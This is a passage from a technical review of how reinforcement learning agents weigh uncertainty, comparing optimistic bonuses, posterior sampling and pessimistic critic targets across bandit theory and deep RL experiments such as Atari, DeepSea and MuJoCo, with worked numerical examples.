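This matters for the rule μ + βσ because a fixed β gives a fixed η whenever σ shrinks as 1/√n. A larger β makes permanent lock-in less likely but does not rule it out. An ensemble that relies on resampling alone can do even worse after a bad start, because if the better arm had lost all four times, its σ would be zero.

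For pessimists, the theorem gives the same lower bound on failure as for neutral customers, however strong their pessimism and even if it varies between customers. When the gap between the products is small, this bound is proportional to one over the square root of the number of initial ratings, so a hundred times as many ratings reduce it only tenfold. Pessimists can fail more often than this bound, and they did in simulations. Banihashem and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, with average rewards of 0.5 ± 0.05 or 0.5 ± 0.01, and failures became more common as customers went from optimistic to neutral to pessimistic.

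They also prove an upper bound on the regret of optimists, which shows what too much optimism costs. Without its constants and a slowly varying factor, it is

TΔe^(−η) + η/Δ

The first term is the loss from getting stuck, and the second is the loss from trying the worse arm while its bonus is large. With a million choices and a gap of 0.1, the sum is about 36,800 at η = 1 and 1,870 at η = 4. It reaches its minimum of about 102 at η = 9.2, then rises to 500 at η = 50. The omitted constants would change these numbers, but the best η would still grow with the logarithm of T. An agent that will make more choices therefore needs more optimism, though a thousandfold increase in T adds only about 7 to the best η in this formula.

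Only some choices need to be optimistic. Suppose each customer is an optimist with probability q and otherwise behaves in any way the model permits. The regret bound keeps its form, but its second term is divided by q. If 1% of customers are optimists, this term is a hundred times larger, but it still does not grow in proportion to T. The optimists try the better product often enough to establish its quality. After that, the margins are so narrow that even a pessimist scores it higher. The result relies on shared ratings, because pessimists must see the optimists' experiences to learn from them.

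### When neutral agents do well

Neutral agents, called greedy in this literature, are attractive in practice because they don't take risks in order to explore. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) note in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that when the choices affect people, exploration puts the current user at risk, mostly for the benefit of future users. Neutral agents also do well in some settings.

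One such setting has a very large number of good arms. If the arms' average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and there are far more than √T arms for T choices (far more than 100 for 10,000 choices), a neutral agent's regret per choice tends towards zero. The agent may wrongly abandon many good arms, but it soon finds another that is nearly as good as the best and keeps giving high rewards.

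Variety in the situations the agent faces can also replace deliberate exploration. Suppose an agent prescribes one of two drugs, and the benefit of each changes linearly with the patient's age. If one drug looks better for young patients and the other for old patients, the agent will prescribe both when it sees patients of both kinds. Because the relationship is linear, what it learns about a drug from patients of some ages applies to all ages.

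Slivkins and colleagues found that a neutral agent that knows the true rewards belong to a finite list of possibilities can get stuck if the list contains what they call a decoy, and succeeds if it doesn't. In the lock-in example, the true averages are 0.5 and 0.6, and a decoy would be 0.5 and 0.25. The first arm's payouts would be the same in both cases, so an agent that plays only this arm can never tell them apart. If the agent knew that the two averages add up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because learning that one arm pays 0.5 would reveal that the other pays 0.6.

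A neutral agent's regret grows only logarithmically if the problem has no decoy, but if it has one, some initial data give the agent a nonzero chance of getting stuck forever. Almost any sensible algorithm also succeeds on problems without decoys, so the neutral agent's success there is little evidence in its favor. Decoys are common. When rewards are a linear function of the arm's features and there is no outside context, neutral agents fail on almost all problems. With varied contexts, they succeed if rewards are linear but mostly fail if the only assumption is that similar contexts and arms have similar rewards.

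"Fail" here means that regret grows in proportion to T. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the proven chance of getting stuck can be extremely small, and they cite large-scale experiments in which the neutral agent performed well in some settings. An engineer with a limited number of choices to make could reasonably accept a risk that small.

### Adding up optimism over many steps

In most reinforcement learning problems, the agent makes a sequence of decisions, so it can add its bonus either at each step or once to the total. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent's estimate of the reward at each step has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent. An agent that adds one standard deviation at every step raises its estimate of the total by 100. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is √100 = 10. A weight of β = 1 at each step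 therefore has the same effect as β = 10 on the total.

This is because the agent assumes the best about every step at once. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the true reward at any one step has about a 16% chance of being at least one standard deviation above its estimate, but the chance of this happening at all 100 steps is 0.16¹⁰⁰. If the errors instead had a common cause, such as a sensor that reads too low throughout, they would not cancel. The total would then have a standard deviation of 100, and the sum of the bonuses would be right. The agent can distinguish these cases only if it measures its uncertainty about the total. An ensemble can do this if each member predicts the whole value and trains on its own target.

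Osband and Van Roy found this problem in UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that builds a separate confidence range for each state and action. They gave it 1,000 episodes (complete runs) of data from simple tasks in which the agent had no decisions to make. As the researchers added states or steps, the algorithm's optimistic value estimates became far too high, even when it had the exact rules for how states followed one another.

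Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why such overestimates are costly by splitting regret into two parts. Let V* be the true value of the best policy, V the true value of the policy that the agent follows, and Ṽ the agent's estimate of V. Then

V* − V = (V* − Ṽ) + (Ṽ − V)

If V* is 10, Ṽ is 12 and V is 7, the regret of 3 is the sum of V* − Ṽ, which is −2, and Ṽ − V, which is 5. Optimism keeps the first part at or below zero, so the regret can be no larger than the second part, the agent's overestimate of its own policy. The agent must therefore be optimistic enough that its estimate is at least the best policy's value, but its overestimates must still shrink as it learns. With neural networks, the second requirement is harder to meet. Pacchiano and colleagues found that an optimistic agent with several learned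 models of its environment can fixate on the least accurate ones, and then most of the experience it collects is of little use.

### Acting on one random estimate

Posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, explores without a bonus. The agent keeps a posterior distribution over possible environments, draws one at random and acts as if it were the real one. For the bandit, it draws a plausible average for each arm and chooses the arm with the higher draw. If the agent starts out treating every average between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the better arm in the lock-in example gets the higher draw about 19% of the time, so the agent returns to it after about five choices on average, even though its best guess still favours the worse arm.

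When the posterior is a normal distribution, each draw equals μ + zσ, where z is a random number with an average of zero. In effect, the agent gives each arm's uncertainty a new weight at every choice, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It still tries uncertain arms because some of their draws are high.

For a task with many steps, the agent draws a complete model of the environment before each episode, works out the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends. This handles the 100-step problem without any adjustment. The draw is too high at some steps and too low at others, so the total for a given policy typically differs from its mean by about 10, not 100.

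Posterior sampling has much the same theoretical guarantees as optimism when regret is averaged over environments drawn from the agent's prior. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) established the link for bandits and related problems, and Osband and Van Roy extended it to sequences of decisions. Given the data so far, the true environment and the sampled one have the same probability distribution. The value the agent expects from its policy therefore equals, on average, the value of the truly best policy, so the first part of the regret in Pacchiano and colleagues' formula averages zero. As a result, posterior sampling has at most about twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm whose proof follows the standard steps. That algorithm's loose margins appear only in the proof for posterior sampling and don't affect how it acts. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning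 via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes this as an advantage, since the performance of an optimistic algorithm depends heavily on how its designer builds in the optimism.

Osband and Van Roy compared the methods on a chain of N states. Each episode lasts N steps, and the agent earns a reward on average only if it moves right at every step. If an agent explores inefficiently, the number of episodes it needs grows as 2ᴺ, which is about a billion for N = 30. They tested chains of up to 100 states, with ten runs for each length. Learning time grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2 and N³ for posterior sampling, so doubling the chain's length multiplied it by about 32 and 8, respectively. Every run of posterior sampling found the best policy.

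The theory does not fully explain this result, because it concerns an average over environments that the prior makes likely, and Osband and Van Roy chose these chains to be difficult. The result also compares posterior sampling with only one kind of optimism, that of UCRL2. Pacchiano and colleagues report that UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm from 2017 that adds its bonus directly to the value estimate, has a regret bound proportional to √(HSAT), where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T now the total number of steps. Osband and Van Roy proved a bound proportional to H√(SAT) for posterior sampling and only conjectured that it could match √(HSAT). With 100 steps per episode, the proven bound for UCBVI is smaller by a factor of ten. UCRL2 therefore fails because of its separate bonuses, and an algorithm that is optimistic about the whole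 value can avoid this failure.

Both approaches become harder with large neural networks. UCBVI requires counts of how often the agent has visited each state and action, and posterior sampling requires a posterior to draw from. An ensemble can approximate the posterior if the agent picks one member at random and acts on its estimates, but a small ensemble contains few possibilities. If ten members were independent draws from the posterior in the lock-in example, there would be about a 12% chance that none favoured the better arm. The agent would then be unlikely to try that arm again, whichever member it picked.

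## Does adding disagreement help deep reinforcement learning agents explore?

In a bandit, an agent can count how often it has tried each arm and base its bonus on that count. An agent that plays a video game from the screen rarely sees the same image twice, so counts are of little use. Deep reinforcement learning agents, which estimate values with large neural networks, need another measure of how much they have left to learn, and the disagreement σ is a natural candidate.

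### An early test on Atari games

Ian Osband and three co-authors used an ensemble for exploration in 2016. Their algorithm, bootstrapped DQN, has one network that processes the screen and several output layers, called heads, that each estimate the value of every action. The agent picks a head at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. This imitates posterior sampling, and sticking to one head lets the agent carry out a plan that yields reward only after many steps.

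Chen, Sidor and colleagues (2017), in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles*, kept the heads but replaced the random pick with optimism. Their agent had ten heads and took the action with the highest μ + 0.1σ. They also tested a version without a bonus, which took the action rated highest by the most heads. They trained every agent on 49 Atari games for 40 million frames, with two trials per game, and scored it by its best average over any 100 consecutive episodes.

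| Method | Games with the best score, out of 49 | Sparse-reward games with the best score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 7 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote of ten heads | 9 | 2 |
| Highest μ + 0.1σ of ten heads | **30** | 2 |

In the other two games, two methods tied for the best score. Comparing the optimistic agent with the vote is the fairest test of optimism, because both agents have the same kind of ensemble. The optimistic agent scored higher in 35 games and lower in 14. If the two methods were equally good, a split this favourable to optimism would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Some gains were large, such as from about 30,000 to 60,000 points in Demon Attack. Others, such as 33.96 against 33.92 in Freeway, are too small to distinguish from chance with two trials.

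The advantage disappeared in the games with sparse rewards, where exploration should matter most. In Montezuma's Revenge, the optimistic agent's best average was 4 points. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 142.5 for A3C+, which gives extra reward for rarely seen screens, though A3C+ had trained for 200 million frames. One likely reason for the optimistic agent's low score is that its ten heads had no random priors to keep σ above zero before the agent found a reward.

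The weight was also small. If one action has a σ of 5 and another a σ of 2, a weight of 0.1 adds only 0.3 more to the first, so the bonus mostly affects choices between actions that look almost equally good. The results therefore support using a little optimism to learn ordinary games better, but not to find distant rewards.

### Separating optimism from planning

Filos and colleagues tested exploration more directly, first in the 5×5 grid where the agent's data lacked the top-left cell. The grid had no rewards, so the agent ignored μ and took the action with the highest σ. Over 100 repetitions starting from the opposite corner, it reached the missing cell more often than a random or greedy agent, and about as often as an agent with a separately trained ensemble. The result shows that σ can guide an agent towards a gap in its data from several steps away. The agent did not learn during the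 test, so the result does not show that this improves learning.

To test agents that learn, the researchers used Walker, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk from camera images. At each step, the robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on its height and forward speed, up to a total of 1,000. To make exploration harder, the researchers replaced every reward below a threshold with zero. At a threshold of 0.5, a robot that shuffles forward slowly receives no reward, so it gets no signal that it should go faster.

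The base agent, Dreamer, acts on a learned policy. Three variants use Dreamer's model to improve each action before taking it (online planning). One plans with the ordinary value estimate, one with the mean of the implicit ensemble (the estimates from simulations of different lengths), and one with μ + 0.1σ. The table shows average scores over three runs, with standard errors.

| Agent | No threshold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
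|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1000 | 720 ± 10 | 570 ± 60 | 80 ± 50 |
| Planning without the ensemble | 1000 | 540 ± 30 | 240 ± 50 | 40 ± 30 |
| Neutral planning, μ | 1000 | 860 ± 40 | 690 ± 70 | 210 ± 60 |
| Optimistic planning, μ + 0.1σ | 1000 | **1000** | **1000** | **330 ± 70** |

At a threshold of 0.3, the optimistic agent scores 430 more than Dreamer. Neutral planning accounts for 120 of this gain, and optimism adds the remaining 310, which is more than four times the standard error of the difference. The gain from neutral planning comes from averaging the estimates, since planning without the ensemble scores far below Dreamer.

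At a threshold of 0.5, the gain is less certain. Neutral planning adds 130 and optimism another 120, but the standard error of the second difference is about 92 with only three runs, so optimism may have made no difference. The optimistic agent also had a tuning advantage, because Filos and colleagues chose its weight from five candidates between 0.05 and 10, while the neutral agent has no weight to choose.

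An explicit ensemble of value functions did almost as well as the implicit one, with 980 at a threshold of 0.3 and 280 at 0.5. So the evidence favours optimism about values on this task, whether σ comes from the explicit or the implicit ensemble.

### Trying an action for the first time

Many exploration methods add a bonus to the reward instead of to the value estimate. Random network distillation (RND), for example, trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network. Its error is large in unfamiliar states, and the agent receives this error as extra reward when it reaches one.

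The agent learns about such a bonus only after receiving it. Suppose it has often gone left in some state but never right. Because it has never collected the bonus for going right, nothing in its data raises the estimate for that action, and it may keep going left. Wahab and colleagues use the term first-visit optimism for a bonus that is already high before the first try.

Their algorithm, Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE), provides this by adding a bonus directly to each action's estimated value to get its score. The bonus is the largest error among predictors of known random functions. Suppose there is one such function, with a value of 2 for left and 3 for right, and its predictor outputs 1.9 and 1. The bonuses are then 0.1 and 2. If the agent estimates the value of left at 1 and right at 0, the scores are 1.1 and 2, so it goes right. Wahab and colleagues also prove that the initial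 score of any given action exceeds any chosen level with high probability, given suitable random starting parameters and a large enough bonus scale.

The researchers tested coverage in DeepSea, a square grid where the agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. The usual version gives a reward of 1 only if the agent goes right every time, and a small penalty for most moves to the right. On a grid with 50 rows, an agent that moves at random has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of finding the reward in each episode. For this test, they removed the rewards and counted how many of the 1,275 reachable cells each agent visited in 10,000 episodes.

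VBE visited every cell, even with a single random function. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors covered grids of 30 and 35 rows but not the larger ones. RND and ACB, another method that adds bonuses to rewards, reached about 300 cells on the largest grid and then found few or no new ones. In a variant of VBE, the predictors were trained to copy the random functions directly instead of learning them step by step as value functions. This variant covered more cells than RND but fewer than VBE, which fits the concern that the errors of directly trained predictors shrink too soon.

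VBE also learned fastest and reached the best final performance on four small tasks with rewards. Each task had 30 runs, except DeepSea, which had five. RND and ACB failed on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car earns a reward only at the top of a hill.

In River Swim, one of the tasks, an agent can appear to explore well by accident. A fish receives a reward of 0.005 for drifting downstream or 1 for swimming a long way upstream. In the standard version, positions upstream have larger coordinates, and randomly initialised networks often output higher values for larger inputs, so an agent can prefer to swim upstream before it has learned anything. Wahab and colleagues reversed the coordinates to remove this advantage.

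On six Atari games, VBE's lead was smaller. Over three runs per game, it had done better than bootstrapped DQN in every game after 25 million steps, and about as well as RND in Breakout, Pong and Qbert. RND was slightly better in Pitfall, ACB overtook VBE in Gravitar, and no agent did well in Private Eye. The comparison did not include an ordinary Double DQN agent that takes occasional random actions, so it does not show whether VBE improves on the simple method it is meant to replace.

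### Longer tasks and simulated robots

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested their algorithm, DEVOTE, on longer tasks with continuous actions. DEVOTE trains two actors. The first maximises the estimated task value, and the second, optimistic actor maximises that value plus a bonus for unfamiliar states and actions. The optimistic actor collects all the data, but the training targets for the task values assume that the first actor chooses the next action, so the bonus can direct exploration without inflating those values.

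Like VBE, DEVOTE can favour an action it has never tried, because the bonus for an action includes that action's own residue (the uncancelled part of a random prior) as well as later residues.

The baselines were SAC, RND, SOMBRL, and Thompson sampling with an ensemble of agents and random priors. All shared the same SAC base. SAC itself explores only through the randomness of its actor, while SOMBRL gives extra reward where a learned model of the environment is uncertain. Each agent ran five times on each of three tasks without rewards, and the researchers measured how much of the environment it covered.

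| Task | What the agent had to cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 50 × 50 | Cells of the grid | DEVOTE matched the best baseline |
| Spiral maze | Positions in the maze | DEVOTE covered most; Thompson sampling did well and RND failed |
| Cheetah, a running robot | Combinations of velocities | DEVOTE covered most; Thompson sampling helped little |

SAC did poorly on all three, and SOMBRL improved on it every time. RND also beat SAC on DeepSea, but in Wahab and colleagues' experiments, RND had largely stalled on a grid of the same size with the same number of steps. The two groups built RND into different base algorithms, so a baseline's poor result may reflect its implementation as much as its exploration method.

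Two further tasks had easily found rewards that led the agent into a trap. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving towards a goal, but a wall blocks the direct route. The robot has to give up some of this reward to walk around the wall, and receives 2,500 for reaching the goal. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm earns reward for lifting a cube up to a height of 15 cm. The target is higher and about 68 cm to the side, and the arm receives 1,250 for bringing the cube there. The reward for lifting doesn't indicate the target's direction.

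DEVOTE had the highest return on both tasks after 40 million steps and reached the goals sooner than the baselines. RND was the only baseline to solve AntMaze. These results are stronger evidence for optimism than the coverage tests, because an agent that only seeks novelty could cover a maze without learning to earn the reward.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues also removed parts of DEVOTE one at a time in the three tasks without rewards. Training values and uncertainty separately helped in all three. In the spiral maze, periodically resetting part of the networks mattered most, because the unexplored region keeps moving as the agent advances. In Cheetah, the random-wave priors and the way DEVOTE passes uncertainty back through time mattered more.

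DEVOTE's choice to sum the absolute values of future residues conflicts with the theory of optimism over many steps. Absolute residues cannot cancel, much like the step-by-step bonuses of UCRL2. For 100 independent, normally distributed residues with standard deviation 1 and no discounting, the absolute total averages about 80, while the signed total has a standard deviation of 10. Yet absolute residues improved coverage in both continuous tasks. This may be because there were no rewards to exploit, so exploring too much did no harm.

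Tuning helped DEVOTE somewhat, because the researchers chose the length scale of its priors separately for each task, after preliminary runs that measured how well the agent explored with each setting. They did not compare DEVOTE with VBE. All their tasks give the agent coordinates and velocities instead of images, so the results do not carry over directly to Atari.

### When the bonus follows errors

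Pacchiano and colleagues reported in 2020 that optimistic agents tend to fixate on their least accurate models. This tendency is hard to correct when the models are neural networks, because more data may not help if the network cannot fit it. The bonus then stays high, and the agent keeps returning to a region where it has little left to learn.

Later algorithms weaken this link between prediction errors and exploration. In VBE and DEVOTE, the bonus depends on errors in predicting random functions instead of rewards, and it is not added to the targets for the task's values. Wahab and colleagues found that VBE's bonuses always fell to zero in their experiments, though they know of no theory that guarantees this while the policy keeps changing.

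Fitting the random prior function can be difficult. In Cheetah, whose state has 17 dimensions, DEVOTE explored best with the smoothest priors tested (length scale 7.5). In the two-dimensional spiral maze, it explored best with the most rapidly varying priors (length scale 1). Diaz-Bone and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to cancel a complicated prior in many dimensions. Where the network fails to cancel the prior, familiar states still look new. The bonus can therefore reintroduce the errors that Pacchiano and colleagues described, even when the agent predicts the task's rewards well.

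Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, address errors in the reward estimate itself. If an agent adds a bonus to a reward it has estimated from very little data, the sum includes the full error of that estimate. Their algorithm, a Bayesian one, instead mixes the two:

mixed reward = (1 − P) × estimated reward + P × E

Here E is the agent's epistemic uncertainty about the action, multiplied by a scaling factor, and P is E divided by its maximum. When the agent is very uncertain, it largely ignores the estimated reward and explores. As it learns, P falls and the agent relies more on the estimated reward.

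Suppose two actions both have a true average reward of 0.5, but a few early trials give estimates of 0.9 and 0.1. Let E be 0.8 for both, with a maximum of 1. Adding E gives 1.7 and 0.9, which leaves the 0.8 gap due to luck unchanged. The mixed rewards are 0.82 and 0.66, which reduces the gap to 0.16, so other considerations, such as where each action leads, can have more influence on the choice.

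The mixture is not always optimistic. With an estimate of 0.9 and an E of 0.5, the mixed reward is 0.7, below the estimate. Ma and Lee therefore base their proof on a weaker condition, quasi-optimism. For an environment with S states and A actions, they show that regret over T steps grows at most in proportion to

√(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A / (1 − γ)²

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term matches the best possible rate, and it dominates once T reaches about S³A/(1 − γ). With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, that is 40 million steps, so the guarantee of near-optimal regret concerns very long runs even in small environments.

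Ma and Lee report that EUBRL learns efficiently on tasks with sparse rewards, long horizons and randomness. The algorithm keeps a Bayesian belief about the environment and repeatedly solves the resulting model. Their result supports discounting unreliable rewards, but a deep agent would have to approximate both the belief and the solution, so its measure of uncertainty could also be wrong.

### How large the bonus should be, and what it should respond to

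An agent can explore poorly even with an accurate measure of its ignorance if the bonus is the wrong size. Chen et al. and Filos et al. used weights of 0.1, while VBE used 10 on Atari and DEVOTE used 1. These weights multiply different quantities, so they do not by themselves show how optimistic each method is.

The same algorithm may also need different settings for different tasks. Chen and colleagues added a second bonus for disagreement among the heads about which action to prefer. It improved learning in some games but not overall, and its best sensitivity setting varied from game to game. DEVOTE can keep its weight at 1 across tasks because it rescales each task's values.

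Where the scale is applied also matters. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors multiplies each prior by a scale, and the scaled prior affects the training targets. Wahab and colleagues point out that multiplying this scale by 10 multiplies the variance that the prior adds to the targets by 100, which can make learning harder. VBE avoids this because its scale affects only the choice of action.

A bonus can also reward discoveries that are irrelevant to the task. For example, ten light switches in a robot's room have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A robot that seeks new states has a reason to try them all, even if the switches do not affect its reward. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to bonuses that do not depend on reward. An ensemble of value estimates can avoid the problem if its members learn that the switches make no difference, because σ then falls even for combinations the robot has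 not tried.

VBE and DEVOTE lack this advantage because their bonuses measure unfamiliarity whether or not it matters for reward. But they can explore before the agent has found any reward, which is where the ten heads on Atari had trouble. DEVOTE's success in AntMaze and PickAndPlace shows that this tradeoff can be worthwhile when the estimated value of the task also guides the agent. RND, which also rewards novelty, solved AntMaze, but in PickAndPlace it moved the cube through fewer positions than SAC did without any bonus.

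## Why do many agents subtract disagreement while they learn?

VBE and DEVOTE keep their bonuses out of the training targets for task values. TD3 and SAC give disagreement a negative weight in their targets, because value estimates tend to be too high even without a bonus.

### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a state offers ten actions, all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. An agent that uses the highest estimate as the value of the state therefore overrates the state. This overestimation bias grows with the number of equally good actions, from 0.56 for two to 2.51 for a hundred, and is proportional to the size of the errors. It shrinks when one action is clearly the best, because the errors then affect the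 choice less.

An actor-critic agent has the same problem, because the actor learns to exploit the critic's mistakes along with its correct estimates.

The bias can reverse a decision. Suppose the agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 1 or move to the state with ten worthless actions. With γ = 0.9, its estimate of the value of moving averages about 1.4, so it will often give up the reward.

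In a bandit, an agent that overrates an arm will try it and correct the estimate. When an agent trains on its own estimates, the error can spread before the agent corrects it. Soffair, Di-Castro and colleagues (2024) explain in *SQT* that errors that average zero turn into a consistent overestimate, which the training targets then carry from state to state.

To see how far the overestimation can spread, suppose there are no rewards, so every true value is 0. Suppose also that every state has ten actions and every estimate has a fresh error of the same size. In the last state, the highest estimate averages 1.54. One step earlier, with γ = 0.9, the targets average 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4, and picking the highest of ten estimates adds another 1.54, for a total of about 2.9. One step before that, the total is about 4.2. Far enough back, it approaches 1.54/(1 − γ), which is 15.4 at γ = 0.9 and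 154 at γ = 0.99.

Real rewards enter the targets too, so experience can eventually correct these values. But each target relies on an estimate for the action the actor would take next, even if the agent has never tried that action. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashSAC* that errors in the estimates for rarely or never tried actions compound when an agent trains many times on stored experience.

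### Putting the penalty in the target

The usual remedy is to train the critics towards

r + γ(μ − kσ)

where k is positive, so the weight β in the target is −k. For each recorded step, the actor proposes an action for the next state, every critic estimates its value, and all the critics then train towards the resulting target. TD3 and SAC take the estimates from slowly updated copies of the critics, so the target does not jump with every training step.

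With two critics and k = 1, this gives the smaller of the two critics' estimates, which TD3 and SAC use in a method called clipped double Q-learning. SAC's target also includes a bonus for keeping the actor's choices random.

The amount of bias the minimum removes depends on how the agent picks the action. The table uses the ten worthless actions from before and assumes two critics with independent errors of standard deviation 1. The last column shows a state with only one action, so the agent has no choice to make.

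| Action picked by | Value used in the target | Average with ten actions | Average with one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | First critic's estimate | 1.54 | 0 |
| First critic | Second critic's estimate | 0 | 0 |
| First critic (as in TD3) | Lower estimate | −0.05 | −0.56 |
| Lower estimate (as in SAC) | Lower estimate | 0.67 | −0.56 |
| Mean of both | Mean of both | 1.09 | 0 |

With ten actions, TD3's combination almost exactly cancels the bias, while SAC's removes a little over half of it. With one action there is no bias to cancel, so both underestimate the value by 0.56. A real actor falls between these two cases because it follows the critic's errors imperfectly.

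The table also depends on the errors being independent. Two critics trained on the same data and targets will share some mistakes, and taking the minimum of their estimates cannot remove those.

Shared errors may also explain why the method in the second row works less well in practice than in the table. *Double Q-learning*, an older method, uses one estimator to pick the action and another to evaluate it, which gives an unbiased result here. *ADDQ* (2025) tested a version of this idea in SAC-type agents on simulated robots, where it performed much worse than taking the minimum.

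Taking the minimum can leave values too low, but that may be the safer error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial text, argues that underestimation may merely slow an actor's improvement, whereas overestimation can drive it towards actions that only appear valuable. Improvement slows partly because the actor explores too little.

### How small penalties become large

A penalty in the target accumulates in the same way as the bias. Suppose the policy is fixed and σ is the same at every step. Let d be the total amount by which the penalty lowers each value estimate. The target falls by γkσ because of the penalty at the next step, and by another γd because the estimate for the next step is itself too low. So

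d = γkσ + γd, which gives d = γkσ / (1 − γ)

This generalises the earlier example, in which the penalty was 1 at every step. At γ = 0.99, the fall is 99kσ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100 at this γ, so with k = 1 and σ = 0.5 the fall is 49.5, about half of the possible range.

In practice, σ varies from state to state. Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, give the corresponding result: for a given policy, the pessimistic and neutral values differ in proportion to the expected discounted sum of the critics' disagreements. If σₜ is the disagreement t steps ahead, the gap for the target above is

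neutral value − pessimistic value = k × expected value of (γσ₁ + γ²σ₂ + γ³σ₃ + …)

A constant σ gives the formula for d again, but an uneven σ can also change which action ranks highest. Suppose one route is worth 50 and has a σ of 0.1 at every step, while another is worth 60 and has a σ of 0.3. With k = 1 and γ = 0.99, their pessimistic values are 40.1 and 30.3, so the agent prefers the worse route. Nauman and Cygan conclude that training on pessimistic targets does not lead to the best policy while the critics still disagree.

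k is hard to set because the bias and the penalty both accumulate. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that exceeds the bias by only 0.1 per step makes the values about 10 too low, and one that falls short by 0.1 makes them about 10 too high.

### Subtracting more than the minimum

Some agents penalise disagreement more heavily than TD3 and SAC do. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, a paper from the AAMAS conference, propose a method called Ensemble Std. It starts from the lowest estimate and subtracts a further multiple of σ:

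r + γ(lowest estimate − ασ)

With two critics, this is the same as setting k to 1 + α, so α = 0.2 corresponds to β = −1.2 in the target.

Soffair and Katz added the penalty to TD3 and SAC on six simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo suite. They trained each agent five times for a million steps and tried values of α from 0.1 to 1. The table shows the average scores, in thousands, for α = 0.2, which had the best average gain for both algorithms.

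| Task | TD3 | TD3 with penalty | SAC | SAC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Cheetah | 9.6 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Walker | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Ant | 3.8 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Humanoid | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Standup | 155 | 152 | 119 | 153 |

The paper reports average gains of 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for SAC. The scores support the TD3 figure, but most of that gain comes from Ant, and the average gain over the other five tasks is about 9%. TD3's scores on Ant had a standard deviation of 4.1 around a mean of 3.8, so a few failed runs may account for much of the difference. For SAC, the scores give an average gain of only about 11%. At α = 1 they give a loss of about 5.5%, but the paper reports a gain of 14%.

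The statistical support is also mixed. Soffair and Katz report significant gains at every α for SAC, but only at α = 0.1 for TD3. They also average each configuration's best scores, which can favour erratic agents because picking the best scores overstates performance more when scores vary more.

They also tested the penalty offline, on datasets from four of these robots, by adding it to TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded actions. The best average gains were 11.8% on data from untrained agents, 4.3% from partly trained agents and 6.5% from near-optimal agents. The best α differed between datasets with no clear pattern. On data from untrained agents, α = 0.2 gained 11.5%, almost as much as α = 1.

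Soffair and Katz found that critics trained with the penalty disagreed less, and they present this as evidence that the penalty counters overestimation. But critics can agree on a value that is too high. A direct test would compare the critics' estimates with the returns the agent receives.

### A correction or an attitude?

An engineer may subtract kσ to correct estimates that she knows are too high. The right k is then the one that cancels the bias, or zero if there is no bias. She can check her choice by letting the agent act and comparing its estimates with its returns.

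Pessimism as an attitude lowers the score of an uncertain action even when the mean estimate is right on average. In the earlier choice among A, B and C, suppose the means of 4, 5 and 4 are unbiased. An engineer who only wants to correct errors would leave them unchanged, and the agent would pick B. An agent with β = −1 would still pick A. Comparing its scores with actual returns could not show that this choice was a mistake, because its score of 3.59 for B is not a prediction of B's return. Nauman and Cygan interpret the pessimism of TD3 and SAC as this kind of attitude, a preference about uncertainty that utility theory can describe.

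σ is only a rough guide to how much bias to correct. In the one-action column of the earlier table, the critics disagree as much as in the other columns, but there is no bias. The bias comes from errors and selection together, whereas σ measures only the part of the errors that the critics do not share.

SQT, a forerunner of Ensemble Std, partly separates the two purposes. It averages σ over a batch of training examples and subtracts a multiple of this average from every target in the batch. The penalty therefore does not single out the actions on which the critics disagree most. Soffair and colleagues nevertheless report that adding this penalty to TD3 raised the score by 31.8% on Humanoid and 4.3% on Ant, with no change on Walker. This suggests that lowering all the targets may help in itself, as a correction would, but the average gain of 12% comes almost entirely from one task and five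 runs.

If the minimum is mainly a correction, an agent should be able to drop it once something else keeps overestimation under control.

### Critics that control overestimation in other ways

One alternative is to restrict the critic network itself. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network so that they stay within a similar range for every input. This prevents an unfamiliar action from producing extreme signals that lead to an extreme value estimate. For example, if the input vector to the critic's final layer always has length 10 and that layer's weight vector has length 5, the weighted sum must lie between -50 and 50. The critic can still be wrong, but its errors can't grow as much as they pass from target to target.

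In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) directly compared this approach with pessimism. They built 64 versions of SAC from different combinations of techniques and ran each ten times on 14 tasks, half from the DeepMind Control suite and half from MetaWorld, a suite of robot-arm tasks. They measured overestimation as the difference between the critic's estimate and the average return from simulated runs of the policy.

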